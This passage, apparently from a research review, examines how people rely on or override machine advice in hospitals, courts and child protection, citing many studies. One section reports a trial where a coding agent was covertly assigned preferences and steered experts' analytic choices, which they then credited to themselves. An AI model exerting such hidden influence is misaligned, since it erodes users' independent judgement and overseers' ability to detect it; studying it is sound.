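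A hospital can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the machine orders observation while a physician tells the nurse to send the patient home, the nurse needs to know which order to follow. The hospital has to decide this in advance, and the physician and the nurse should both be able to see the machine's order.

### Defaults, deadlines and reversals

Most hospital decisions allow minutes or hours, so designers must choose what happens if nobody responds in that time. Suppose the machine proposes to discharge a man with a 2% risk and gives the physician ten minutes to respond. As before, she finds 80% of events and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If she reviews the case, the expected loss is 0.92, not counting her time. If she doesn't respond, the expected loss is 2.00 if the default is discharge and 2.36 if it is observation.

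| How often she responds | Expected loss, default is discharge | Expected loss, default is observation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% of the time | 1.46 | 1.64 |

Whether she responds matters much more here than which default the department chooses, so the deadline should be longer than the time an emergency usually keeps her away. The default can also affect how often she responds, since she may stop checking orders that will go through without her. The hospital should record silence separately from agreement, or it won't notice if she stops checking.

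In the table, discharge looks like a slightly better default than observation, but only if the 2% risk is right. If the true risk is 4%, as it was for patients like these in the earlier calibration check, observation is a much better default. Observation is also easier to reverse.

A reasonable rule is to let the machine act at once when a person can easily undo the action, and to require approval when she cannot. An AI agent, for example, might draft an email without asking but need approval to send it. The exception is that the machine may act without approval when waiting would do irreversible harm, such as when an aircraft is seconds from hitting the ground.

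Whoever sets the margin or the deadline has more power than anyone who decides a single case. Widening the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 would add discharge to the shortlist for the 58-year-old woman and for every patient like her. A physician on shift should be able to overrule the machine for her own patient, but not change the margin for everyone. The people who are accountable for the department's losses should make that decision, and the hospital should record each change and the reason for it.

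### Does more automation turn more failures into harm?

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose that greater automation raises the chance that a machine's failure becomes harm. Their formula is:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of the harm

In Srivastava and Sah's example, a lender's machine handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each failure that leads to harm costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures lead to harm, for a loss of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% do, and the loss falls to $225,000. They assumed these percentages and leave testing the formula on real incidents to future work.

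The formula leaves out the harm that people cause. In the comparison at the start, physicians left four of the machine's ten errors uncorrected at one hospital and eight at the other. The formula counts only these errors, so human review seems to help at both. But physicians also replaced some of the machine's good choices with bad ones, which brings the totals to 6 and 14 bad decisions. The second hospital would therefore do better with full automation.

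Fighter aircraft are another counterexample, because the failure is usually the pilot's and more automation prevents harm. Lockheed Martin cites Air Force figures that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

The formula also assumes that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the machine fails. Srivastava and Sah admit that this may be wrong, for example if a company tests a highly automated system more or less carefully than a less automated one.

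Their main real-world case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after an error in new software. They estimate a 98% chance of failure by dividing that loss by an assumed maximum of $500 million and then by an assumed 90% chance that a failure would cause harm. But a single loss cannot show how likely it was. Their figures also suggest that better testing would have cut the expected loss to $45 million, compared with $74 million for stronger oversight. This fits poorly with their conclusion that the firm should have spent more on oversight and less on accuracy.

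Knight Capital's losses show how quickly harm can grow when nobody can stop a machine in time. The firm lost almost $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. The fastest way to halt trading would have been another automated system, such as a rule that stops all orders once losses pass a fixed amount.

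## Testing whether people follow the machine when they should

In most hospital decisions, a physician has time to accept or reject the machine's proposal, and patients benefit only if she rejects the bad ones. A department can test whether its physicians do this by using past patients whose outcomes it knows. Physicians judge each case alone, then again with the machine's advice.

### Counting the disagreements

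Suppose a physician and the machine each judge 100 past chest-pain patients, with only two options, home or hospital.

| Who is right | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the machine | 20 |
| Only the physician | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

The machine is right for 80 patients and the physician for 70. They disagree about 30, and only there can the advice change her decision. Let a be the share of the machine's correct advice that she accepts in those disagreements, and b the share of its wrong advice that she rejects. Then

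correct decisions = 60 + 20a + 10b

A physician who accepts the machine's advice at a fixed rate, regardless of the case, can never beat the machine. At a rate of 75%, she accepts on average 15 of the 20 correct suggestions and rejects 2.5 of the 10 wrong ones, for a score of 77.5. Accepting every suggestion gives 80, the machine's score. To beat the machine, she has to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice, and by a wide enough margin.

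| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Berg | 90% | 50% | 83 |
| Dr Cole | 70% | 50% | 79 |

Dr Cole would have to reject more than 60% of the wrong advice to make up for the correct advice he rejects. His result of 79 is still nine better than that of a physician alone, so a study that didn't also test the machine alone would report a success.

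The rate of over-reliance also depends on what the researchers divide by. Dr Berg follows wrong advice for five patients whom she would have judged correctly on her own. That is 5% of all patients, but 50% of the disagreements in which the machine was wrong.

These calculations all require the physician's own first answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of software for reading thyroid scans, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the machine's result and the final decision, and counting the changes from right to wrong as well as those from wrong to right.

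### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition of over-reliance depends on hindsight. A physician who follows advice that is 90% likely to be right has chosen well, even if the advice turns out to be wrong for this patient. The definition also counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal options as just as much of an error as a gross misjudgement.

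Their alternative starts from the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the machine. Dr Berg's is 23 out of 30, or 77%, and Dr Cole's is 19 out of 30, or 63%. The right level depends on what the physicians can see. Suppose the electrocardiogram trace is poor for 10 of the 30 patients, and the machine is right about only two of them. For the 20 with a clear trace, it is right about 18. The best policy is to follow the machine only when the trace is clear, which gives 60 + 18 + 8 = 86 correct decisions at a reliance level of 67%.

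Guo and colleagues then ask how well a perfect reasoner would do if it had to follow the machine exactly as often as the real person did. The difference between 86 and that score is the reliance loss, caused by following the machine too often or too rarely. The difference between that score and the person's own is the discrimination loss, caused by following the machine in the wrong cases.

| | Dr Berg | Dr Cole |
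|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 77% | 63% |
| Best possible score at that level | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| Actual score | 83 | 79 |
| Reliance loss | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.2 | 6.2 |

Dr Cole's reliance level is closer to the ideal than Dr Berg's, yet he makes more mistakes. Urging him to trust the machine more would do little good, but teaching him to look at the quality of the trace might help a lot. (To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that a perfect reasoner could gain over the better partner alone, here 86 − 80 = 6.)

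Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with the help of a machine about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either alone, but explaining the machine's answers brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the machine. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the machine somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Almost all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was so much better than the participants that even a perfect reasoner would have gained almost nothing from their opinions, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity.

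Their main calculation probably exaggerates the discrimination loss, because it assumes that a perfect reasoner could tell from the details of each case who would be right. A coarser calculation, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions.

### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores). But they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This loss appeared on tasks that involved making a decision, and combinations did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, than on decision tasks.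 Combinations outperformed the better of the two when people alone did better than the AI alone, but fell short of it when the AI alone did better.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost no overlap in studies. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. The pattern was the same:

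| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI's score alone. The other experiments would have missed Dr Cole's problem.

In the 2026 data, AI helped people most when it was stronger than they were. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a strong machine can raise a person's score a lot and still leave it below the machine's own score. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the task came closer to beating the better partner than experiments without that division. But these comparisons are between experiments that differ in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the results as ideas to test.

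The averages don't reliably predict results at any one hospital. By the usual statistical measure, about 94% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage.

### Radiologists with good and bad advice

Agarwal and Moehring, two of the economists who ran the fact-checking experiment, had earlier studied professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they and their colleagues varied whether radiologists saw a machine's predictions for an X-ray and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the machine did not use. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, while the machine's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others.

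The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the machine's prediction too little weight relative to their own view, and they treated the two as independent. If a radiologist and a machine both react to the same shadow, the machine's prediction adds little new evidence, but the radiologist may count the shadow twice. The first mistake leads to under-reliance and the second can lead to over-reliance, so a radiologist who makes both could rely on the machine a reasonable amount overall and still decide badly. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the machine alone than to a radiologist with the machine's help.

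The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much stronger effects of bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
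|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures may include mistakes the radiologists would have made with no suggestion, so they are an upper limit on the harm from following wrong suggestions.

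### Asking for the person's view first

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 participants, along with two other designs meant to make people think, which made them wait for the advice or request it. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard.

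The remedy did worse in a trial published in November 2026. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone learned at the start that the machine had been 96% accurate in validation. Its real accuracy over the four successive sets of ten recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and zero. In the last set, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

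Half of the participants saw the machine's answer before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and then saw the machine's answer and could change their own.

Across both groups, participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. When the machine was 90% accurate, they would have done better to copy it. In the later blocks they did better than the machine but worse than the first answers of those who had listened without it. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People with the machine should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The participants failed the first standard at the start of the trial and the second after that.

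The trial showed no sign of the expected benefit from committing to an answer before seeing the machine's. In the last block, participants who committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the machine's answer first. With 24 people in each group, chance could explain that gap. There were only two possible answers and the machine was always wrong, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite.

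Only six of the 48 people mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed. The confidence ratings suggest why so few noticed. Among those who answered before seeing the advice, the accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the machine. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the machine.

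Buçinca and colleagues compared their designs with advice that came with an explanation, while participants in the heart-sound experiment saw only a label. Those participants also had little practice with recordings, since only one in six had used digital auscultation before. A cardiologist listening to a patient might be less willing to change a first answer.

A hospital still has good reasons to ask physicians for a first answer, because doing so preserves their private information and makes it possible to measure reliance. But it should not rely on this question to protect patients from a broken machine, since counting the machine's errors would protect them better. A machine that is right 96% of the time would make four or more errors in fewer than 1 in 2,000 sets of ten cases, so a hospital that soon learned the true diagnoses could have raised the alarm during the second block.

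### Time pressure

When the answer is a number, a person can follow advice part of the way. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the machine estimates 60%, and she settles on 50%, she has given the machine's advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. A weight of 0.5 is about right when the advice is as accurate as her own estimate and independent of it. According to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, but general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way.

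Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour-cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a machine's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts were more accurate with the machine. But in about 7% of consultations, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct estimate. Reviews of other medical fields report rates of 6% to 11%.

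The time limit made such reversals worse, with final estimates further from the truth, but not more common. The experts gave the machine's estimate almost as much weight as their own, and more when they were hurried. Those with more experience, or more confidence when working alone, relied on it less.

Everyone worked alone in the first round, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Experts who repeat an estimate after two weeks also sometimes change it without any advice, so a few of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. The effect of the time limit is more convincing, because the researchers could compare hurried and unhurried estimates within the same round.

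A reversal rate alone would not have shown that effect. In the emergency department, wrongly changing a risk estimate from 2% to 3% might mean a needless night of observation, but wrongly changing one from 30% to 1% would send home a patient with a high risk of a heart attack. The department should therefore add up the losses that the changes cause on busy and quiet shifts.

### When more than one answer is defensible

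All of these measures require decisions to have a right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied decisions that don't have one. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend an advisory programme to all its farms or end it. The specialists worked with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic.

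The analysis involved four choices in which both options were reasonable. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences in levels, or comparing changes over time |
| Farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled |
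| Weighting | By production, or equally per farm |

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The specialists didn't know that anyone had assigned the agent a preference.

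Across the four analytical choices, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them. This is another reason to doubt that forming a view first gives much protection against the agent's influence.

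The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds, a supervisor who checks only the final recommendation does so after the agent has largely determined it.

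Afterwards, the specialists correctly recalled most of what they had chosen, and over half of them felt that they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This is another reason to measure reliance from what people do rather than from their own accounts.

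This is hard to call over-reliance. Someone with no strong view on whether to weight farms equally loses nothing by accepting a reasonable suggestion, and someone who switches after hearing a good argument may be acting sensibly. Herdağdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the specialists were persuaded or just went along. The coin flips measure influence, meaning how often the choice would have changed if the agent had preferred the other option, but they can't show how much influence is too much.

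Influence can matter even when nobody makes a mistake. Choosing between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost is partly a judgement about what the cooperative should value. In the emergency department, an agent helping to draw up the loss table might argue for a loss of 50 instead of 100 for a heart event at home. Both figures are defensible, but with 50 the 58-year-old woman is sent home. If hundreds of hospitals consulted the same agent, they might all choose 50, and their agreement would look like independent support for that figure.

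The trial made the agent's influence easy to find. *Everything but the Software* (2026) notes that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences and used one task and one model. According to KIberblick, they registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. An agent with milder preferences would probably have less influence, although its users might have less reason to notice that influence.

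Refusing the agent's help could be worse. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. That comparison was not randomised. The researchers recruited 61 people, and 50 of them used the agent. If the other 11 supplied the analyses done without it, 55% is only six people. According to the same report, the researchers suggest having agents present the best case for both options or ask for the user's position first, but the trial tested neither approach.

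Reliance is easier to judge when the finished work can be plainly wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

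### How laboratory conditions change the results

Like the trials that divided cases by risk, most of these experiments gave people little or no information that the machine lacked. The heart-sound participants could not examine the patient or see other test results, and the pathologists had only an image. Their overrides may therefore look worse than they would in clinical practice.

A laboratory experiment also fixes the machine's input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound software that assessed thyroid nodules. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' biopsy recommendations were no more accurate with its help (69.8% before, 69.2% after). Five patients are too few to say much about accuracy in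 general, but the range shows that a person can reduce the machine's accuracy before it gives any advice.

Short exposure to a machine could bias the results in either direction. Physicians who use one for years may learn where it fails, or they may come to trust it more and lose practice in judging for themselves. Experience alone may not correct a mistaken belief. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a machine wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians saw patients with and without this label recover equally often, yet they treated the "sensitive" patients more often and rated the treatment as more effective for them, even in an experiment where it had no effect on anyone.

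The frequency of errors may matter most. The mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the heart-sound machine in half of all cases. Suppose the emergency department improves its machine until it is right for 98 patients in 100, while Dr Berg's skills stay the same:

| | Machine right for 80 | Machine right for 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 69 |
| Only the machine right | 20 | 29 |
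| Only Dr Berg right | 10 | 1 |
| Neither right | 10 | 1 |
| Dr Berg with the machine's advice | 83 | 95.6 |

She still accepts 90% of the correct advice and rejects half of the wrong advice. Her overrides added three correct decisions with the weaker machine but remove 2.4 with the better one. She would have to accept more than 98% of the better machine's correct advice to match it. But wrong advice now misleads her for only one patient in 200, down from one in 20. An experiment with frequent machine errors can therefore exaggerate both the harm from following the machine and the benefit of overriding it.

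These counts weight all errors equally, but some errors cause the department greater losses than others. With the better machine, Dr Berg wrongly rejects its advice for 2.9 patients in 100 and rightly rejects it for 0.5. If the 2.9 are healthy people whom she keeps for observation, they add a loss of 5.8. If the 0.5 are patients who would have had a heart event at home, observing them avoids a loss of 40. If both are true, her overrides reduce the department's loss by 34.2 per 100 patients, although they lower her accuracy.

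The department would need many cases to find out which kind of override its physicians make. Dr Berg is right and the better machine wrong about only one patient in 100, so a test that included 50 such patients would need about 5,000 unselected patients. The department could instead select past cases in which the machine was wrong, but physicians who saw many of these in one session would soon learn to distrust the machine more than they do at work.

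## Tracking overrides in courts and child protection

Daily use can supply the thousands of unselected cases that such a test needs, if someone keeps the right records. Researchers have used court and child-protection records to find out whether people improve on a risk score when they override it.

### What to record

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a court's software estimates a 22% probability that a man will miss court or commit an offence if the judge releases him. It counts such misconduct as a loss of 100 and a needless jailing as a loss of 50, so it recommends release. The judge jails him anyway. The court should record:

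| Item | In this invented case | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| The software's inputs and version | Two earlier arrests, version 3 | Recomputing the score if an input was wrong |
| The risk of each action | Release 22, jail 39 | Finding similar cases |
| The recommendation, and whether the judge saw it | Release, seen | Telling an override from a chance disagreement |
| The decision and who made it | Jail, Judge Ruiz | Comparing judges |
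| The reason | He threatened a witness | Finding facts that the software lacks |
| The outcome | Unknown, because he was in jail | Keeping "no offence" apart from "no chance to offend" |

Judges should pick their reason for overriding the software from a short list and add a comment, because different reasons need different fixes. If they often cite threats to witnesses, the court can add that fact to the software. If they say that a criminal record is wrong, a clerk should correct it. If they think jail does more harm than the software assumes, the court needs to reconsider the losses the software uses.

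The reason given for an override may not be the real one. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Judges who do this when they agree with a score may be just as selective in the reasons they give for rejecting one.

### Why the override rate says little

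*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to jail, or 18% overall. A court whose judges jailed many low-risk defendants and released no high-risk ones could have the same overall rate. The rate also didn't distinguish good judges from bad ones, since those who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse.

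A judge can agree with all the software's risk estimates and still override it if she assigns a greater loss to needless jailing than the software does, and so has a higher risk threshold for jail. Training her to estimate risk better would not change that threshold.

Override rates can fall without decisions improving. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges went back to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

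### Kentucky and Virginia

After Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory, the share of defendants whom judges released without requiring bail money rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that rise had disappeared. These figures come from a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways". An evaluation after a few months would have overestimated the reform's lasting effect.

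A recommendation can change decisions even when the score behind it stays the same. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes another Kentucky study, in which Albright compared cases where judges did and did not receive a recommendation. For marginal defendants, recommending lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to judges being able to share the blame for a mistake when they have a recommendation. But some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores widened.

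Judges in Virginia received risk scores when sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other aims. A sentencing judge may lawfully consider more than risk. For example, she might give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because she thinks he is less to blame, even if his age makes another offence more likely. Her override would then look like a bad prediction, even though she wasn't trying to predict whether he would reoffend.

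*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that these tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only slightly, if at all.

### Missing outcomes

Bail is easier to study than sentencing because the law usually gives the judge a narrower aim. But a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the records don't show what he would have done if released.

Suppose the software recommends jail for 100 defendants. The judge releases the 50 who seem safest to her, and 5 of them offend. Of the 50 she jails, 20 would have offended. The true rate for the whole group is 25%, but a court that looks only at the people she released will see 10% and conclude that the software overestimates risk.

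Suppose the judge jails another 50 people whom the software would release. None of them can offend, so her record looks perfect, even if 48 of them would have caused no trouble. Such mistakes go unnoticed, although a wrong decision to release may end up in the newspapers.

Making extreme assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released does not help much. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that none would have misbehaved and then that all would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

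### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

One solution is to choose at random which cases come with a recommendation. Suppose a judge handles 1,000 cases of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no offence | 600 | 610 |
| Released, offence | 150 | 145 |
| Cash bail required | 250 | 245 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each contains about the same number of people who would have behaved well if released. With the recommendation, the judge correctly released 10 more of them, so she must have required bail needlessly from 10 fewer. She also made 5 fewer mistaken releases, so her errors fell by 15 in total, although nobody knows how many of the 250 bail decisions were needless. The calculation works only if the recommendation affects defendants only through her decision. It would fail if she told them their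 scores and this changed how they behaved.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new offence and committing a violent one. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit.

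In the interim data on 1,891 cases, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge could not see it and 24.5% when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation changed some decisions but did not measurably reduce errors. Following it automatically would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

That last result may be due more to the cut-off than to the scores. The judge required cash bail in a quarter of cases when not shown the recommendations, while the formula called for it in more than a third. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless a county considers misconduct very harmful. A more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better. The data cover only one judge, so they can't show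 how much judges differ.

### How many judges improve on the algorithm

The mid-Atlantic city had 62 judges, and its court assigned cases to them almost at random within each shift. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate the missing outcomes:

1. They took all defendants with risk scores at or below some cut-off and compared the share each judge released with the rate of misconduct among those people.
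2. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a judge who releases everyone. As the judges had similar mixes of defendants, this estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including people whom other judges jailed.
3. They repeated this for other cut-offs, to find how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm released any given share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores.
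4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges did not look worse just for being lenient.

Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The *Review of Economic Studies* has since published the paper with the same 90% estimate.

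Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or were arrested again, which is 13.2 of every 100 defendants. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 of every 100 would have done so. Jailing 17 of every 100 defendants therefore prevented misconduct by only 1.5 of them, or about 9%, so the jailed defendants were apparently less risky than the released ones. However, the margin of error on the 14.7 is about two points, so the true share of jailed defendants who would have missed court or been arrested again could be as high as 20%.

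The share of judges who beat the algorithm is also uncertain, ranging from almost none to about a fifth. Judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second, so the differences between them were not just luck. Years of experience made no measurable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

This result doesn't contradict the one from Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a formula with its own, stricter cut-off, whereas Angelova and colleagues tested whether an algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do when both release the same number.

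### Screeners who corrected a faulty score

Child-protection workers face a similar problem when someone reports that a child may be in danger. They cannot investigate every family, and if they don't visit, they may never learn whether the child was safe.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines a hotline whose risk-scoring software had a technical fault. The software miscalculated inputs about families' past contact with child services, but screeners could still look up the correct records, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. The researchers compared the score each screener saw with the score the software should have shown, so they could tell whether an override was in the right direction without waiting for an outcome.

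Screeners were more likely to order an investigation when the displayed score was lower than it should have been. More than half of the families they chose to investigate despite a score wrongly shown as between 11 and 15 later received services.

Decisions overall also seemed to improve after the hotline introduced the software. The share of investigated reports that led to services rose from 18% to 21%, and the share that investigators linked to an already open case rose from 19% to 23%. But other things may have changed at the same time, and receiving services is only a rough sign that a child needed help. There is stronger evidence that screeners can catch a fault when they have the original records, which they could not have done from the score alone.

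### Giving social workers a risk score

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and chose about 30%. For a random selection of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's history and did not reflect the new allegation.

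The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. According to the February 2026 version of the paper, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injury by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). An index of six hospital measures linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, so the evidence is promising but not strong.

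When teams could see the score, they apparently chose better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. A log of overrides would not have shown this improvement. Teams would seem to have ignored the score, because they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see it.

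The paper also concludes that people with the score would do better than the score alone. This is less certain, because the trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, its estimated results were slightly worse than those of people with the score, but chance could explain the difference.

In a second randomised trial, by contrast, decisions did move towards the score. For *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo gave supervisors in Northampton County a score alongside the usual records for 4,752 child referrals. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits because they depend on who is watching the family. In Colorado, later reports hardly changed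 even though the hospital measures improved.

### Why the findings differ

The social workers had important information that the software lacked, because they knew the new allegation. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had less private information, since they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes. The report contained some facts that the algorithm left out, and judges differed in how they used them. In a survey, judges who beat the algorithm gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

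Incentives also differ, because a judge who fears blame for a release has a reason to jail people who are probably harmless. The weaker judges in the city became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a violent offence while on release, even though that case was almost no evidence about the next defendant.

People sometimes override the software because they have a different aim from the one it was built for. A score for the risk of harm does not measure how much an investigation would reduce that risk. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated within the past year, and another visit might have added little. A team could reasonably pass over one of them to visit a child with a lower score whose situation had just changed.

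People and risk scores can also be biased. When the Colorado teams worked without the score, they investigated Black children with below-median risk at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children at that level. The gap almost disappeared when the teams had the score, though only 170 children in the trial were Black. But if the agency had followed the score alone, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

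### Discretion and its limits

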